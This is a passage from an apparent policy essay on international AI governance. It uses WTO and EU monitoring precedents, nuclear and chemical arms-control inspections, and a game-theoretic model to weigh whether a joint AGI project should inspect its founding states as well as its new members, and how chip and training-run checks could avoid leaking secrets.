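| UAE and Saudi Arabia, 2025 | Security rules and reporting in return for large sales | Limited; G42 had removed Chinese equipment | Accepted |
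| Malaysia, July 2025 | Permits to export or transit American chips | Limited | Introduced them itself |
| China, July 2025 | Possible tracking and feared remote shutdown | Domestic chips, though weaker | Demanded an explanation from Nvidia |

The Gulf states needed chips and accepted one-sided checks, but need alone can't explain their acceptance, because the second-tier states also needed chips and objected. The United States offered the Gulf states more chips and a partnership, while it offered the second-tier states a capped supply and a low rank. Founders of an AI project could therefore probably persuade some dependent entrants to accept one-sided checks by giving them valuable access to the technology.

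Having an alternative supplier made it easier for China to resist. But China was also the only country in the table with strong reasons to fear an American shutdown, so it is unclear from its case which factor mattered more. A friendly state with its own chip industry would be a better test, but none of these cases involves one. If China applied to join a joint project, both factors would be present, and it would find American control of the tracking system very difficult to accept.

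How the checks work might matter as much as who faces them. Malaysia issued the permits itself, whereas China feared a device that a foreign power might control. A new member could prefer local chip counts confirmed by outside inspectors, even if having each chip send a signal would be cheaper.

None of these governments seems to have asked publicly for a right to track chips in the United States. The Europeans asked to buy chips without restrictions, the UAE wanted better access, and China demanded proof that its chips were secure. A customer gains little from inspecting the seller's data centres, but an entrant that had stopped its own largest training runs would have a much stronger reason to ask for that right.

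## What happens when only new members are monitored after joining?

The World Trade Organization (WTO) and the European Union have admitted countries as full members and then monitored them more closely than other members. China accepted ten years of extra reviews when it joined the WTO in December 2001. Bulgaria and Romania entered the EU in 2007 under a monitoring system that lasted until 2023. These countries resemble entrants to a joint AGI project more than chip importers do, because they could vote while they were being monitored.

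The older members were subject to some checks too. The WTO reviews every member's trade policy, and the European Commission can take any EU country to court for breaking EU law. The new members faced additional monitoring, which is a milder inequality than inspecting only new members and exempting the founders.

### China's ten years of extra reviews

In October 2000 the US Congress made a yearly review of China's compliance a goal of the WTO accession talks, according to the U.S. Code's *Review within the WTO* (2000). China agreed to one in its accession protocol, the WTO's *Accession of the People's Republic of China* (2001). WTO committees would examine how China was carrying out its commitments in their own fields, such as customs or subsidies, and report to the General Council, where every member has a seat. The council could then make recommendations to China.

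*Monitor With No Teeth* (2006), a law journal article on the first two years, compares this transitional review with the ordinary one, which China also had to undergo.

| | China's transitional review | Review of every member |
|---|---|---|
| How often | Every year for eight years, then a final review | Every two to six years, depending on the member's rank in world trade |
| Who reviews | Sixteen WTO bodies, then the General Council | The General Council, meeting as a review body |
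| What they examine | Compliance with particular commitments, including individual laws | Trade policy in general |
| When it ends | Year 10 at the latest | Never |

The transitional review's written terms were much tougher, but the protocol left out most of the procedure. The United States proposed that China send its information 90 days before each meeting, receive questions 60 days before and answer them 30 days before. China replied that a timetable would add to the obligations it had accepted. In the first year, China's papers reached the committees an average of three days before the meetings. China answered questions aloud but not in writing, and in 2003 its representative asked whether it had to answer at all.

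Every report also needed the consent of all members, so China could block any criticism of itself. The committees' reports contained no recommendations. In 2006 the market access committee produced three short paragraphs that listed the documents and referred readers to the minutes. China's representative praised this format as simple and clear, and asked the other committees to copy it. The United States refused, according to the WTO's *Report of the Council for Trade in Goods on China's Transitional Review* (2006). MIRI's draft agreement would give the United States and China a similar veto over findings about themselves.

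#### The complaint of discrimination

At the same meeting, the European representative objected that China had recently called the review discriminatory and said it would not cooperate. Cuba sided with China, complaining of "double standards" because neither the original members nor other recent entrants faced such detailed scrutiny. The American representative conceded that one could call the review discriminatory, but argued that China had also received special treatment in its favour, since the WTO had let it join before it had brought thousands of laws and regulations into line with its rules.

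That is a good argument for a temporary extra check. If Estmark, the imaginary entrant, joined an AGI project before it finished registering its chips, the other members could reasonably ask for extra inspections until it did. But the founders would also start with unregistered chips, and the United States would have far more of them than Estmark. The American argument would therefore also justify extra inspections of the founders in the project's first years.

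#### Did the review change what China did?

At the final review, the US ambassador to the WTO acknowledged that China had made almost all of its reforms in the first five years after joining (Punke, 2011, *Remarks By United States Ambassador To The World Trade Organization Michael Punke*). He said the Chinese government intervened more and more in the economy over the next five. The reviews continued throughout both periods, so they can't easily explain the change. The deadlines for most of China's commitments fell in the first five years, and probably mattered more.

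A dispute over semiconductors shows that the special review was less effective than the WTO's ordinary dispute procedure. Any member can use that procedure against any other, and a loser that doesn't comply may face trade retaliation. China charged a 17% tax on all chips but refunded most of it to domestic producers. Other members complained about this in the first two reviews, but after two years China still kept the refunds. In March 2004 the United States filed a formal WTO case, and Japan, the EU, Mexico and Taiwan asked to join the talks. In July, less than four months after the filing, China agreed to phase the refunds out.

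*Monitor With No Teeth* suggests that a stronger review could have settled the matter earlier, though it says China might have held out anyway to protect its chip industry. The review did give other governments information, and American officials kept calling it useful, but much of that information came only after repeated requests. In the eighth review, the European representative still found many of China's answers "partial and repetitive", while China said the complaints weren't new either, according to the WTO's *Report of the Council for Trade in Goods on China's Transitional Review* (2009).

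China has been more forthcoming in the ordinary reviews. In 2024 its Permanent Mission to the WTO pointed to its written replies, which it had refused to give in the review it faced alone. Equal treatment may have helped, but the ordinary review is also less demanding, since it doesn't test compliance with particular commitments. The disagreements have continued. Kobayashi (2024) recounts that China called much of the criticism in its 2021 review a "wish list", and Third World Network reports that many members in a later review doubted the quality of China's subsidy reports.

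### Bulgaria and Romania

The EU doubted that Bulgaria and Romania had done enough about corruption and weak courts, but let them join in 2007. To keep up the pressure, it created the Cooperation and Verification Mechanism (CVM). ÖGfE, an Austrian research society, describes this as a trade in which Romania gave the EU a large say in its internal affairs and the other members ratified its accession.

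The Commission set four benchmarks for Romania and six for Bulgaria, which also had to fight organised crime. Its experts then reported on each country's progress, usually twice a year until 2012 and less often afterwards. Unlike the WTO committees, the Commission didn't need the country's consent, so its reports could be blunt.

The Commission could do little to enforce the Cooperation and Verification Mechanism (CVM). The accession treaty allowed "safeguard measures" for only three years. The only one the Commission named for the CVM was that other members might refuse to recognise Bulgarian or Romanian court decisions, and it never seriously threatened to use this. Bulgaria did lose €520 million of EU money in 2008, but that was for suspected fraud and mismanagement of those funds, for which any member could lose money.

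#### Better institutions, but not clearly less corruption

Sedelmeier and Lacatus (2019), in *Does monitoring without enforcement make a difference?*, collected 600 assessments of anti-corruption measures from the Commission's reports for 2007–2015 and scored each from 0 (no progress, or a cause for concern) to 3 (very good progress or full compliance). Romania improved considerably and scored highly by 2015. Bulgaria improved less, and by 2015 its score had fallen below its earlier peak.

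The two countries faced the same monitoring and much the same rewards, so these can't explain the difference. Sedelmeier and Lacatus give most of the credit to Romania's own anti-corruption prosecutors and to an agency that checks officials' wealth. The CVM helped protect both. In 2010 a court ruling halted much of the agency's work, and Romania's parliament tried to limit the agency's powers. After the Commission published a very critical report in July, parliament restored the powers in a weaker form.

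Corruption itself is harder to measure, and the results are less encouraging. Sedelmeier and Lacatus found only a weak correlation, about 0.3, between compliance with the CVM and a World Bank index of corruption control. After joining, Bulgaria and Romania averaged 97% of their entry-year scores on the index, while the eight formerly communist countries that joined in 2004 without a CVM averaged 99%. The monitoring may still have helped, because the EU had chosen Bulgaria and Romania for their serious problems, and they might have deteriorated further without it.

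Other researchers disagree about how far Bulgaria and Romania backslid. *Post-Accession Hooliganism* (Ganev, 2013) describes worsening corruption in both, whereas *Monitoring, Money and Migrants* (Levitz and Pop-Eleches) found no systematic backsliding, though reform had slowed. *Post-accession compliance with EU law in Bulgaria and Romania* (Trauner, 2009) found that both countries were adopting EU laws well but seemed to have trouble enforcing them. AI inspectors could miss a similar enforcement problem if they credited an entrant for passing a chip-registration law without counting its chips.

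Romania also backslid after a good record, even though it was being monitored. In January 2017 the Commission offered to close the mechanism if Romania carried out twelve recommendations. Romania then reversed some of its reforms, and in 2018 the Commission added eight more recommendations, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision repealing Decision 2006/928/EC establishing a mechanism for cooperation and verification* (2023). Romania had met them all by 2022.

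#### The link to Schengen

From 2010, some EU governments refused to let Bulgaria or Romania into the Schengen area, where people cross borders without passport checks, until it made more progress under the CVM. Neither system's rules provided for this link, and the Commission objected that both countries met Schengen's own conditions. The link gave the monitors a reward to offer, but the Romanians whom Sedelmeier and Lacatus interviewed broadly agreed that it hadn't helped. Their government could deflect criticism of its record by calling the link unfair.

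In a 2015 survey, 73% of Romanians and 78% of Bulgarians wanted the CVM's monitoring to continue. Romanian campaigners used the reports against their own politicians, and they wanted the EU to monitor other members too, so that those politicians couldn't dismiss the CVM as discrimination. People in an inspected country may welcome inspectors, but one-sided rules make it harder for them to persuade others there.

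### Why did Hungary and Poland escape the mechanism?

Hungary and Poland joined the EU in 2004, when it had no CVM, and they seemed not to need one. SIEPS's *The EU's Cooperation and Verification Mechanism* (2012) cites a finding that by 2005, the eight formerly communist entrants were on average indistinguishable from older members on political rights and civil liberties. But Hungary's government after 2010 and Poland's after 2015 weakened the independence of their courts. The EU was still issuing regular reports on Romania's judges at the time and had nothing equivalent for Hungary or Poland.

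After Bulgaria and Romania joined the EU in 2007, the European Commission monitored them under the Cooperation and Verification Mechanism (CVM). The Austrian Society for European Politics (ÖGfE) writes that the CVM made them "second tier" members, and that Commission reports of very similar faults elsewhere had much less effect. Croatia joined in 2013 without a CVM, so the EU did not apply it to all new members.

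For Hungary and Poland, the EU had to resort to Article 7 of its treaty, under which it can suspend a member's voting rights. All the other members must first agree that the country has seriously and persistently broken the EU's basic values. Hungary and Poland could therefore protect each other, and the cases opened against Poland in 2017 and Hungary in 2018 stalled. The Commission ended Poland's case in 2024, after Polish voters replaced the government.

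The EU chose which members to monitor based on their condition when they joined, but within a decade that was a poor indicator of which members needed monitoring. Founders of an AGI project could change in the same way. The countries on Forethought's list are democracies that might trust one another enough today to skip inspections, but after a few elections that trust could prove misplaced. By then the exempt founders might be able to veto any attempt to end their exemption.

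### Did monitoring everyone work better?

Since 2020 the Commission has published a yearly rule-of-law report on every member, covering courts, corruption, the media and other checks on government. The reports have included recommendations since 2022. When the Commission closed the CVM in September 2023, it said the common report would let it keep monitoring Romania's reforms. The Romanian and Bulgarian governments welcomed the closure as "recognition" of their efforts, according to RFE/RL's *EU Hails End Of Monitoring Mechanism for Romania, Bulgaria*.

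Covering all members equally removed the complaint that the rules singled out two countries, but it didn't persuade governments that disliked the findings. Hungary's justice minister rejected the Commission's first report, attacking its sources and methods.

For Bulgaria and Romania, the common report is probably weaker than the CVM. It has no benchmarks that a country must meet to be released, and the Commission's staff must cover 27 countries. For the other 25, it is stronger than what they had before. The report carries no penalty of its own, but since 2021 the EU has been able to suspend money to any member whose legal failings put the EU budget at risk. In December 2022 the EU froze €6.3 billion meant for Hungary. This decision needed only a qualified majority, so one government friendly to Hungary couldn't block it.

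Even then, Hungary had some bargaining power as a member. In December 2023, after Hungary changed its laws on the courts, the Commission released about €10 billion of other funds. It did so the day before a summit at which Hungary could have vetoed membership talks with Ukraine, and many members of the European Parliament suspected a deal.

In 2024 the European Commission added the candidate countries Albania, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Serbia to its annual Rule of Law Report, which already covered existing EU members. If they join, the same monitoring can continue without a special regime for newcomers. An AGI coalition could likewise publish one inspection report on both founders and applicants, and include applicants while they still have to qualify for membership.

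### Keeping leverage after entry

A candidate for the EU will make expensive reforms because any existing member can block its entry. Once it joins, it has what it wanted, and the EU cannot expel it. China was in a similar position in the WTO. It got most of the benefits of membership at once, and the special trade rules it disliked were due to expire after 12 or 15 years, mostly regardless of how well it cooperated with the reviews.

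Founders who want to keep their leverage over Estmark could therefore hold some rewards back. Estmark might get limited use of the project's model on joining, more computing power after its first clean inspection, and a larger vote later. The Schengen dispute suggests that the accession agreement should include these conditions, because a condition that some members invent afterwards looks like blackmail. The project should also be able to stop providing the rewards. It could cut off access to a model on its own servers, but it couldn't take back a copy of the weights.

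Romania is a partial exception, since it complied fairly well without much reward. It had prosecutors and campaigners who wanted the same things as the monitors. Estmark might have similar allies in an independent chip regulator, but they would find it harder to mobilise voters, because journalists may not find out about a secret data centre as easily as they would about a collapsed corruption trial.

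Holding back rewards would do little to discipline Farland, the imaginary founder, because it would have its vote and its data centre from the first day. Nobody could have refused it entry, either. The other founders would need to make some of Farland's benefits conditional too. Under Forethought's plan, for example, two-thirds of the founders must agree before anyone can unlock the model's weights, so the other founders could refuse to unlock each new model until Farland had passed a recent inspection.

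### Should one-sided checks have an end date?

China's review ended on a fixed schedule, while the CVM was to end only when Bulgaria and Romania met their benchmarks. A fixed date should make extra checks easier to accept, because a government can tell its critics that the inequality is temporary. Chinese officials needed an answer to the domestic backlash that Shaffer and Gao describe, from people who thought China had "sold out" in its accession terms. But China still called the review discriminatory, and the fixed date gave it little reason to cooperate, because answering questions would hardly affect when the review ended.

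Benchmarks reward a new member for complying, but they let the monitors decide when it has done enough. The European Commission concluded in 2019 that Bulgaria had met its benchmarks under the Cooperation and Verification Mechanism and stopped reporting on it, but did not close the mechanism until 2023. In the meantime, the Netherlands gave the mechanism as one reason for vetoing Bulgaria's entry to Schengen, according to BNT's *European Commission formally closes the Cooperation and Verification Mechanism for Bulgaria* (2023).

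An AGI coalition could end the special monitoring of each new member by a fixed date, or earlier if the member met published benchmarks. An independent body would need to judge whether members had met them, since founders might otherwise keep finding new faults.

The checks themselves couldn't safely end on that date. China had less left to reform once it had rewritten its trade laws, but hidden chips become more dangerous as training methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given model halved every year, as in the earlier illustration, a model would need about 1,000 times less after ten years. Estmark's 20,000 hidden chips, which would need almost four years for a 10²⁷ FLOP run today, could then train an equally capable model in a day and a half, if they still worked. From the end date, founders and entrants should therefore be under the same checks, which means extending inspections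 to the founders.

Ten years could also be too long for the new members. China could expect world trade to continue much as before after its reviews ended, but an AGI project might succeed while its founders were still exempt from checks. Estmark would then have accepted one-sided checks throughout the period when it most needed to know what Farland was doing. It would do better to insist that equal checks begin before the project trains any model that might be AGI, whatever the year.

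## What would founders expose by admitting inspectors?

The founders' best argument against reciprocal verification is that inspectors would learn more than they came to find out. A founder that kept every promise could still lose valuable secrets to a team sent only to count chips. If those secrets reached a rival, the founder might be less secure with inspections than without them.

### What could inspectors learn?

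In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare their largest training runs. To confirm a run had stayed within a limit, inspectors might ask how many chips a data centre had, how they were connected, how busy they were and what was passing through the network. The answers could also show how quickly the inspected country could mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks were and which sites did national-security work.

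| What inspectors might learn | How | What someone could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips | Counting racks, reading the register | Estimate how large a model the country could train, and how soon |
| Network design | Seeing cables and switches, reading traffic records | Build a similar cluster more cheaply |
| Training methods | Reading logs or code, rerunning declared work | Train an equally capable model with fewer chips |
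| Military and intelligence work | Seeing customer lists or restricted rooms | Learn what the armed forces use AI for, and when |
| Physical weak points | Walking past the power supply, cooling and guards | Plan sabotage or an attack |

Some of what founders would expose is barely secret, as Epoch AI's estimates of American chips and data centres show. Baker (2023) points out in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that nearly all states have disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities. The United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

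Training methods are much more sensitive, and a leak would hurt the other members as well as the founder, because it would make cheating easier. If an inspector took home a technique that halved the computing power needed for a given model, Estmark's 20,000 hidden chips could do the work of 40,000.

The danger also depends on whom the inspectors work for. An independent agency could keep the raw information from most governments, but a government might plant its own people on the staff. Allies are unlikely to attack, though their companies may compete with the founder's. A new member with close ties to a rival might pass on what it learned. Alliances change, and a founder can't take back what a former ally has learned.

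### How the trade-off can prevent a deal

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states often refuse to give inspectors full access because inspectors who see enough to catch cheating may also see enough to help their own side win a war. This helps explain why states keep paying for arms races that a treaty could spare them. Fear of cheating isn't a full answer, since a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go anywhere.

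Their model has one state that might arm and another that might inspect it. Here, Farland can start a secret AGI programme and Estmark can inspect Farland. Each period has four steps:

1. Estmark either proposes a settlement of the issues that divide the two countries, or takes a costly step such as imposing sanctions, attacking or starting a programme of its own.
2. Farland decides whether to admit inspectors, and accepts or rejects the proposal.
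3. If Farland accepts, it can secretly spend k on its programme, which succeeds with probability λ.
4. If the programme doesn't succeed, Estmark detects it with probability t. Admitting inspectors raises t.

Under a deal, Farland gets better terms for as long as Estmark detects no cheating. Both can gain from this, because without a deal Farland pays for the programme and Estmark may pay to counter it. But Farland will comply only if cheating would cost it at least as much as it could expect to gain:

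δ[λ + t(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

S is the total gain from the deal, so it is the most Estmark can offer as a reward. G is how much better off Farland would be if its programme succeeded than if Estmark caught it. δ is slightly below 1, because both countries value the future a little less than the present.

As an invented example, suppose the deal is worth 100 to the two countries together. Without it, Estmark would get 55 and Farland 35, so S is 10. A successful programme would be worth 85 to Farland, so G is 50. If k is 1 and δ is 0.99, Estmark needs about a 10% chance of detecting a programme that has a 5% chance of success in each period. If the chance of success is 15%, Estmark needs a 59% chance of detection. A founder with millions of chips could finish a secret run much sooner than a small entrant, so inspectors would have to watch the founder more closely.

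Estmark must also prefer keeping the deal to exploiting what its inspectors have learned. This gives a second condition:

1 + δW(t) − k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

W(t) is what Estmark would get from a confrontation after inspecting Farland, and it rises as the inspectors learn more. The other terms on the left are what Farland would get by collecting the current period's benefits, expelling the inspectors and starting its programme. N is the value to Farland if the programme succeeds, and V is what it gets if the programme doesn't succeed at once. The right side is the value of a permanent deal. If the left side is larger, no division of that value can keep both countries in the deal.

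In the example, N is 85, V is 35 and the right side is 100. The inspectors' knowledge could raise Estmark's prospects in a confrontation from 55 to 63.5 before the deal became unworkable. If Farland's programme had a 15% chance of success, the limit would be only 58.5. A powerful founder is therefore especially hard to inspect, because inspectors need to see more of its activities but can safely learn fewer of its secrets.

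The two conditions determine t₁, the lowest level of inspection that would reassure Estmark, and t₂, the highest level that would be safe for Farland. If Estmark can't reach t₁ by watching from outside, a deal is possible only if t₁ ≤ t₂. If inspectors could learn only whether Farland was cheating, Farland could safely accept as much inspection as Estmark wanted, so a deal would always be possible in the model, however tempting it was to cheat.

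Exempting Farland from inspection would protect its secrets, but Estmark would have to rely on satellites, spies and public records. Unless these reached t₁, Estmark would have no good reason to believe Farland's promise. In a version of the model where both states can arm and inspect, Coe and Vaynman find that a mutual deal based on inspections is impossible if the trade-off is too severe for either side. One-sided deals, in which only one state gives up arming, may still be possible.

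The model also assumes that Estmark can punish the cheating it detects. Under the main draft AI agreements, a powerful founder could often block the punishment, so even perfect inspections might not deter cheating.

### Did the trade-off stop earlier agreements?

Coe and Vaynman test their argument on three groups of negotiations. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had to show that it had given up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The security office that had hidden the weapons work also protected Saddam Hussein, who lived in palaces large enough to conceal a weapons programme. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup.

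American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq still had something to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003. AI inspectors could make the same mistake if they treated every refusal to cooperate as evidence of a violation.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could watch under construction. They didn't agree to limit aircraft or armies, which would have required inspectors. Britain feared that inspectors would discover how few weapons it had in store, which the head of its navy ministry called the "bareness of the cupboard". It particularly didn't want France to find out, because France relied on a British promise of help against Germany. The founders of an AI project might also want to hide their weaknesses from allies.

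In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze of their missile forces, partly because neither really wanted inspectors. In 1972 they signed SALT I, which limited missile launchers. Coe and Vaynman credit satellites that could count the launchers. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) gives more credit to a change in the missiles, which by the early 1970s stood in underground silos and no longer looked like the rockets that launched spacecraft.

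Internal documents show that governments worried about the trade-off, but it is harder to show that this worry decided the outcome. Iraq was hiding weapons work in the early 1990s, and Soviet policy on inspections changed under a new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman (2026) argues that domestic changes, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make agreements between adversaries possible.

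### Is AI especially hard to inspect?

Vaynman and Volpe compare 24 military technologies by how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, and how widely armed forces and the economy use them. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses look alike, and a close look reveals more unrelated secrets when the technology is widely used. A technology with both problems falls into what they call a "dead zone", where arms control almost always fails. They place cyber weapons, drones and modern biotechnology there. A treaty does ban biological weapons, but it has no standing inspection system.

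A nuclear power programme can look much like the early stages of a weapons programme, but inspectors who visit power stations learn little about the rest of a country's armed forces. Vaynman and Volpe think this helps explain why so many states admitted nuclear inspectors.

They expect military AI to fall into the dead zone, because inspectors would need to examine the software to learn its purpose. A joint AGI project would have an easier rule to enforce, because its members would give up large training runs of every kind and inspectors wouldn't need to know whether a run was military. But inspectors would still have to distinguish training from everything else a data centre does, which could expose any secrets that banks, laboratories and ministries keep there.

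Better software should let inspectors detect more cheating from less data, but Daley argues that it would also let them extract more secrets from what they collect. A series of brief reports on chip use could show how often a laboratory starts new experiments. Someone who combined these reports with satellite images, job advertisements and published research might work out when the laboratory's next model was due. A government could also store the reports and analyse them years later with better AI.

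In Coe and Vaynman's terms, better analysis raises t, but it also raises W(t). Whether it makes a deal easier depends on which effect is larger, and Daley doesn't measure either. The essay warns of a spiral in which a country that fears spying restricts its data, other countries become less sure that it is complying and demand more access, and the fear of spying grows. Founders couldn't escape the problem completely by refusing inspections, though, because rivals would use the same software on whatever they could see from outside.

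### Three inspections or seven?

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Distant instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three visits a year, and the United States asked for seven.

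Kennedy (1963) explained in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* that the Americans had already lowered their demand from between 12 and 20 inspections to between eight and ten. Khrushchev believed that the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had offered two to four, which Dean denied. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that no interpreter attended the meetings.

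To reassure Khrushchev about spying, President Kennedy offered to accept any reasonable precautions while inspectors travelled to a site, and said Soviet inspectors should have the same rights in the United States. He admitted that a tremor might occur near a secret defence site, but thought the two countries could solve that problem. Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a press report from April 1963, describes a Western compromise of about 30 inspections over seven years.

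In July, Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of three inspections. When the American envoy Averell Harriman told him that the United States had no intention of spying, Khrushchev compared the inspectors to a cat that promises to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone. Harriman reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that he suggested keeping someone in the room with the cat, and Khrushchev replied that it would eat the bacon as soon as that person looked away.

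The two countries and Britain settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which needed no inspectors, and underground tests continued. The gap of four visits a year was only part of the problem, because the two sides also disagreed about how inspections should work. Khrushchev may also have wanted a quick treaty to isolate China, according to Harriman's theory in the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*.

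Scientists couldn't determine whether three or seven visits were enough, and Daley describes both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. An AI coalition could have a similar argument about challenge inspections, and might similarly compromise by banning only what members can see from outside, such as giant new data centres. Such a ban wouldn't cover secret training runs on chips the founders already own.

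### The United States reconsiders its own demands

In the early 1980s, American negotiators proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for a treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The missiles' mobile launchers could hide from satellites. The Soviet Union refused. Coe and Vaynman note that the United States, expecting the Soviets to say no, sometimes proposed inspections it wouldn't have considered safe for itself.

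The Soviets then became more willing to accept inspections. In 1987 their chief negotiator, Yuli Vorontsov, offered to let inspectors inside missile factories, although the latest American proposal would only have put them at the gates. American agencies now had to consider the prospect of Soviet inspectors near their own radar and stealth technology, and the CIA recommended dropping on-site inspections altogether. Officials called the broadest plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a breakfast cereal factory.

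That August, the United States sharply reduced its demands. Officials quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty* said the new plan would prevent cheating without giving the Soviets a chance to spy.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in December 1987, limited inspections to listed sites. It also let each country keep up to 30 resident inspectors at one factory in the other, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. The Americans went to Votkinsk, a closed Soviet city, and the Soviets went to Magna, Utah. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviet Missile Inspectors* reports that they were to stay for 13 years.

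The plant in Utah was still working, with 400 to 500 vehicles entering and leaving each week. Soviet inspectors checked every vehicle that left and patrolled the two-mile fence, according to the Federation of American Scientists. General Lajoie, who headed the American inspection agency, said American escorts went with them "to make sure they do what they have to, but no more".

The treaty's inspections still couldn't guarantee that the Soviets had no hidden missiles, as the CIA's deputy director told senators in the *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*. The United States accepted this uncertainty to keep Soviet inspectors away from its most sensitive sites.

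Soviet leaders had also become more sceptical of their military's objections to inspection. When the government discussed inspections of conventional forces in 1986, the head of the general staff warned that foreigners would "see all that shame", meaning the weakness and disorganisation of Soviet divisions in Europe. The political leaders overruled him. A founder's officials might likewise invoke national security when they mainly wanted to avoid embarrassment.

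Reciprocity made the American demands more reasonable, because the United States had to decide whether it could tolerate the same inspections at home. AI founders that exempted themselves wouldn't have to make that decision, and might impose inspections on new members that they wouldn't accept themselves.

Missile factories were also easier to check than data centres would be. A finished missile has to leave the factory, so inspectors could learn a lot by watching the gate. Inspectors at the gate of a data centre could count the chips that came in and out, but they wouldn't see a forbidden training run.

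### Equal duties with an American exception

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has some of the strongest inspection rules of any treaty. A state suspected of cheating has no right to refuse a challenge inspection. The convention's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours.

American officials had argued about such inspections for years. In 1984 the Office of the Secretary of Defense supported open access to all military and government sites. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the State Department and the intelligence agencies objected that the United States shouldn't propose rules it couldn't accept itself. Vaynman and Volpe add that chemical companies pressed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets.

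The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, but in 1998 Congress passed a law that weakened it at home. The law lets the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security interests. A refusal would probably break the convention, since a national law doesn't cancel a treaty duty, but the inspectors still wouldn't get in. The law also bars samples from American sites from going to laboratories abroad, so other members would have to rely on tests done in American laboratories.

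No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so no one had to find out what would happen. Still, the law set a precedent that any government wanting a similar exception could cite, and the United States would have little standing to object.

An AI founder could do the same thing. Farland could sign a treaty with identical duties for everyone, then pass a law that let its president turn inspectors away from any data centre with military customers. The law might also forbid inspectors to take usage logs out of the country. Entrants that read only the treaty would miss these exceptions, so they should ask to see the founders' national laws before they sign. MIRI's draft at least puts its lighter checks for sensitive sites in the agreement, where everyone can see them.

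### Would entrants be any safer?

Entrants would have secrets too. In 1967, during the negotiations on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use international inspectors to spy on the nuclear industries of Western countries without nuclear weapons. According to Vaynman and Volpe, the officials also thought inspections would show the Soviets that West Germany wasn't secretly building a bomb, which would give them less reason to attack. Estmark might gain similar protection if it had a nervous neighbour.

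A small country may find it harder to keep inspectors away from unrelated secrets. Farland has enough data centres to do its military work in one building and the project's work in another. If Estmark has only one large data centre, its army, tax office and biggest bank may all use it.

Farland would probably be less interested in Estmark's training methods than Estmark would be in Farland's, but Farland would have more power to exploit whatever it learned. If Farland's inspectors found that half of Estmark's chips were idle or broken, Farland could demand tougher terms for access to the project's model. Farland would probably also have a much larger intelligence service, and entrants have good reason to worry about that because the United States used inspections in Iraq for spying.

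Entrants would also find it harder to refuse inspections. The United States could reduce the INF inspections because it was writing the treaty, and Congress could later give the president a way to refuse chemical inspections. Estmark could pass a similar law, but the founders might respond by cutting off its access to chips or the model.

Entrants' data centres would hold some secrets belonging to companies from founding countries. Inspectors at Oracle's data centre in Batam, for example, would see an American company's equipment even if the United States exempted every site on its own territory. American founders would therefore need inspection methods that protect secrets abroad, and they could also use them at home.

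## How can founders be inspected without giving away secrets?

A computer program can check a founder's training code or customers' files without keeping them, whereas a human inspector will remember what they saw. Both sides can read the program beforehand to make sure it retains nothing.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, applies this idea to agreements between states. They think governments could already verify an agreement to pool AI resources, because a joint institution normally gives its members enough information to notice misuse. Nobody could yet verify that a country follows rules on what it computes in its own data centres, but they expect that five years of serious effort would make this possible. A joint AGI project needs both kinds of verification, the first for its shared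 data centres and the second for its members' own.

### Checking the work without seeing it

Suppose Farland, the imaginary founder, has to satisfy Estmark that it hasn't carried out a forbidden training run. Under the Oxford scheme:

1. Engineers from both countries inspect the hardware in Farland's data centre. They leave seals, cameras and other sensors, so that nobody can rewire it unnoticed.
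2. Single-purpose devices on the network turn the data that passes between groups of chips into short codes (cryptographic commitments). A code reveals nothing about the data, but Farland can't later pass off different data as the original, because the codes wouldn't match.
3. Estmark receives the codes, and Farland keeps the data.
4. Later, Farland sends the encrypted data to a second data centre on neutral territory, which the two countries have built and inspected together. Computers there confirm that the data matches the codes.
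5. The neutral centre tests the data, deletes it and releases only the results. Estmark can keep its tests secret too, so that Farland can't prepare for them.

One useful test is to repeat a small part of the declared work. If Farland says that some chips were training a medical model on 14 August, the neutral centre can rerun that step and see whether it gets the same result. Small random differences between runs may make an exact match difficult.

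The centre doesn't have to repeat everything. Suppose a secret run takes up a fraction f of all the chip-hours in a year, and the test always exposes a false record. For a 95% chance of hitting the secret run at least once, inspectors need this many random samples:

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − f), or about 3/f when f is small

A 10²⁷ FLOP run takes 690 million chip-hours, about 0.27% of what the 29 million H100-equivalents in the United States could supply in a year, so inspectors would need about 1,100 samples of one chip-hour each. The same run would use almost 80% of the yearly capacity of Estmark's 100,000 declared chips, so two samples would be enough. A large founder would therefore have to open far more records than a small entrant, but still only a tiny share of its total.

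These calculations are optimistic. Thousands of chips may work together on one training step, so the centre would need more than one chip's records. A cheat might also forge records that pass the test, and Baker and colleagues list detecting such forgeries as an unsolved problem.

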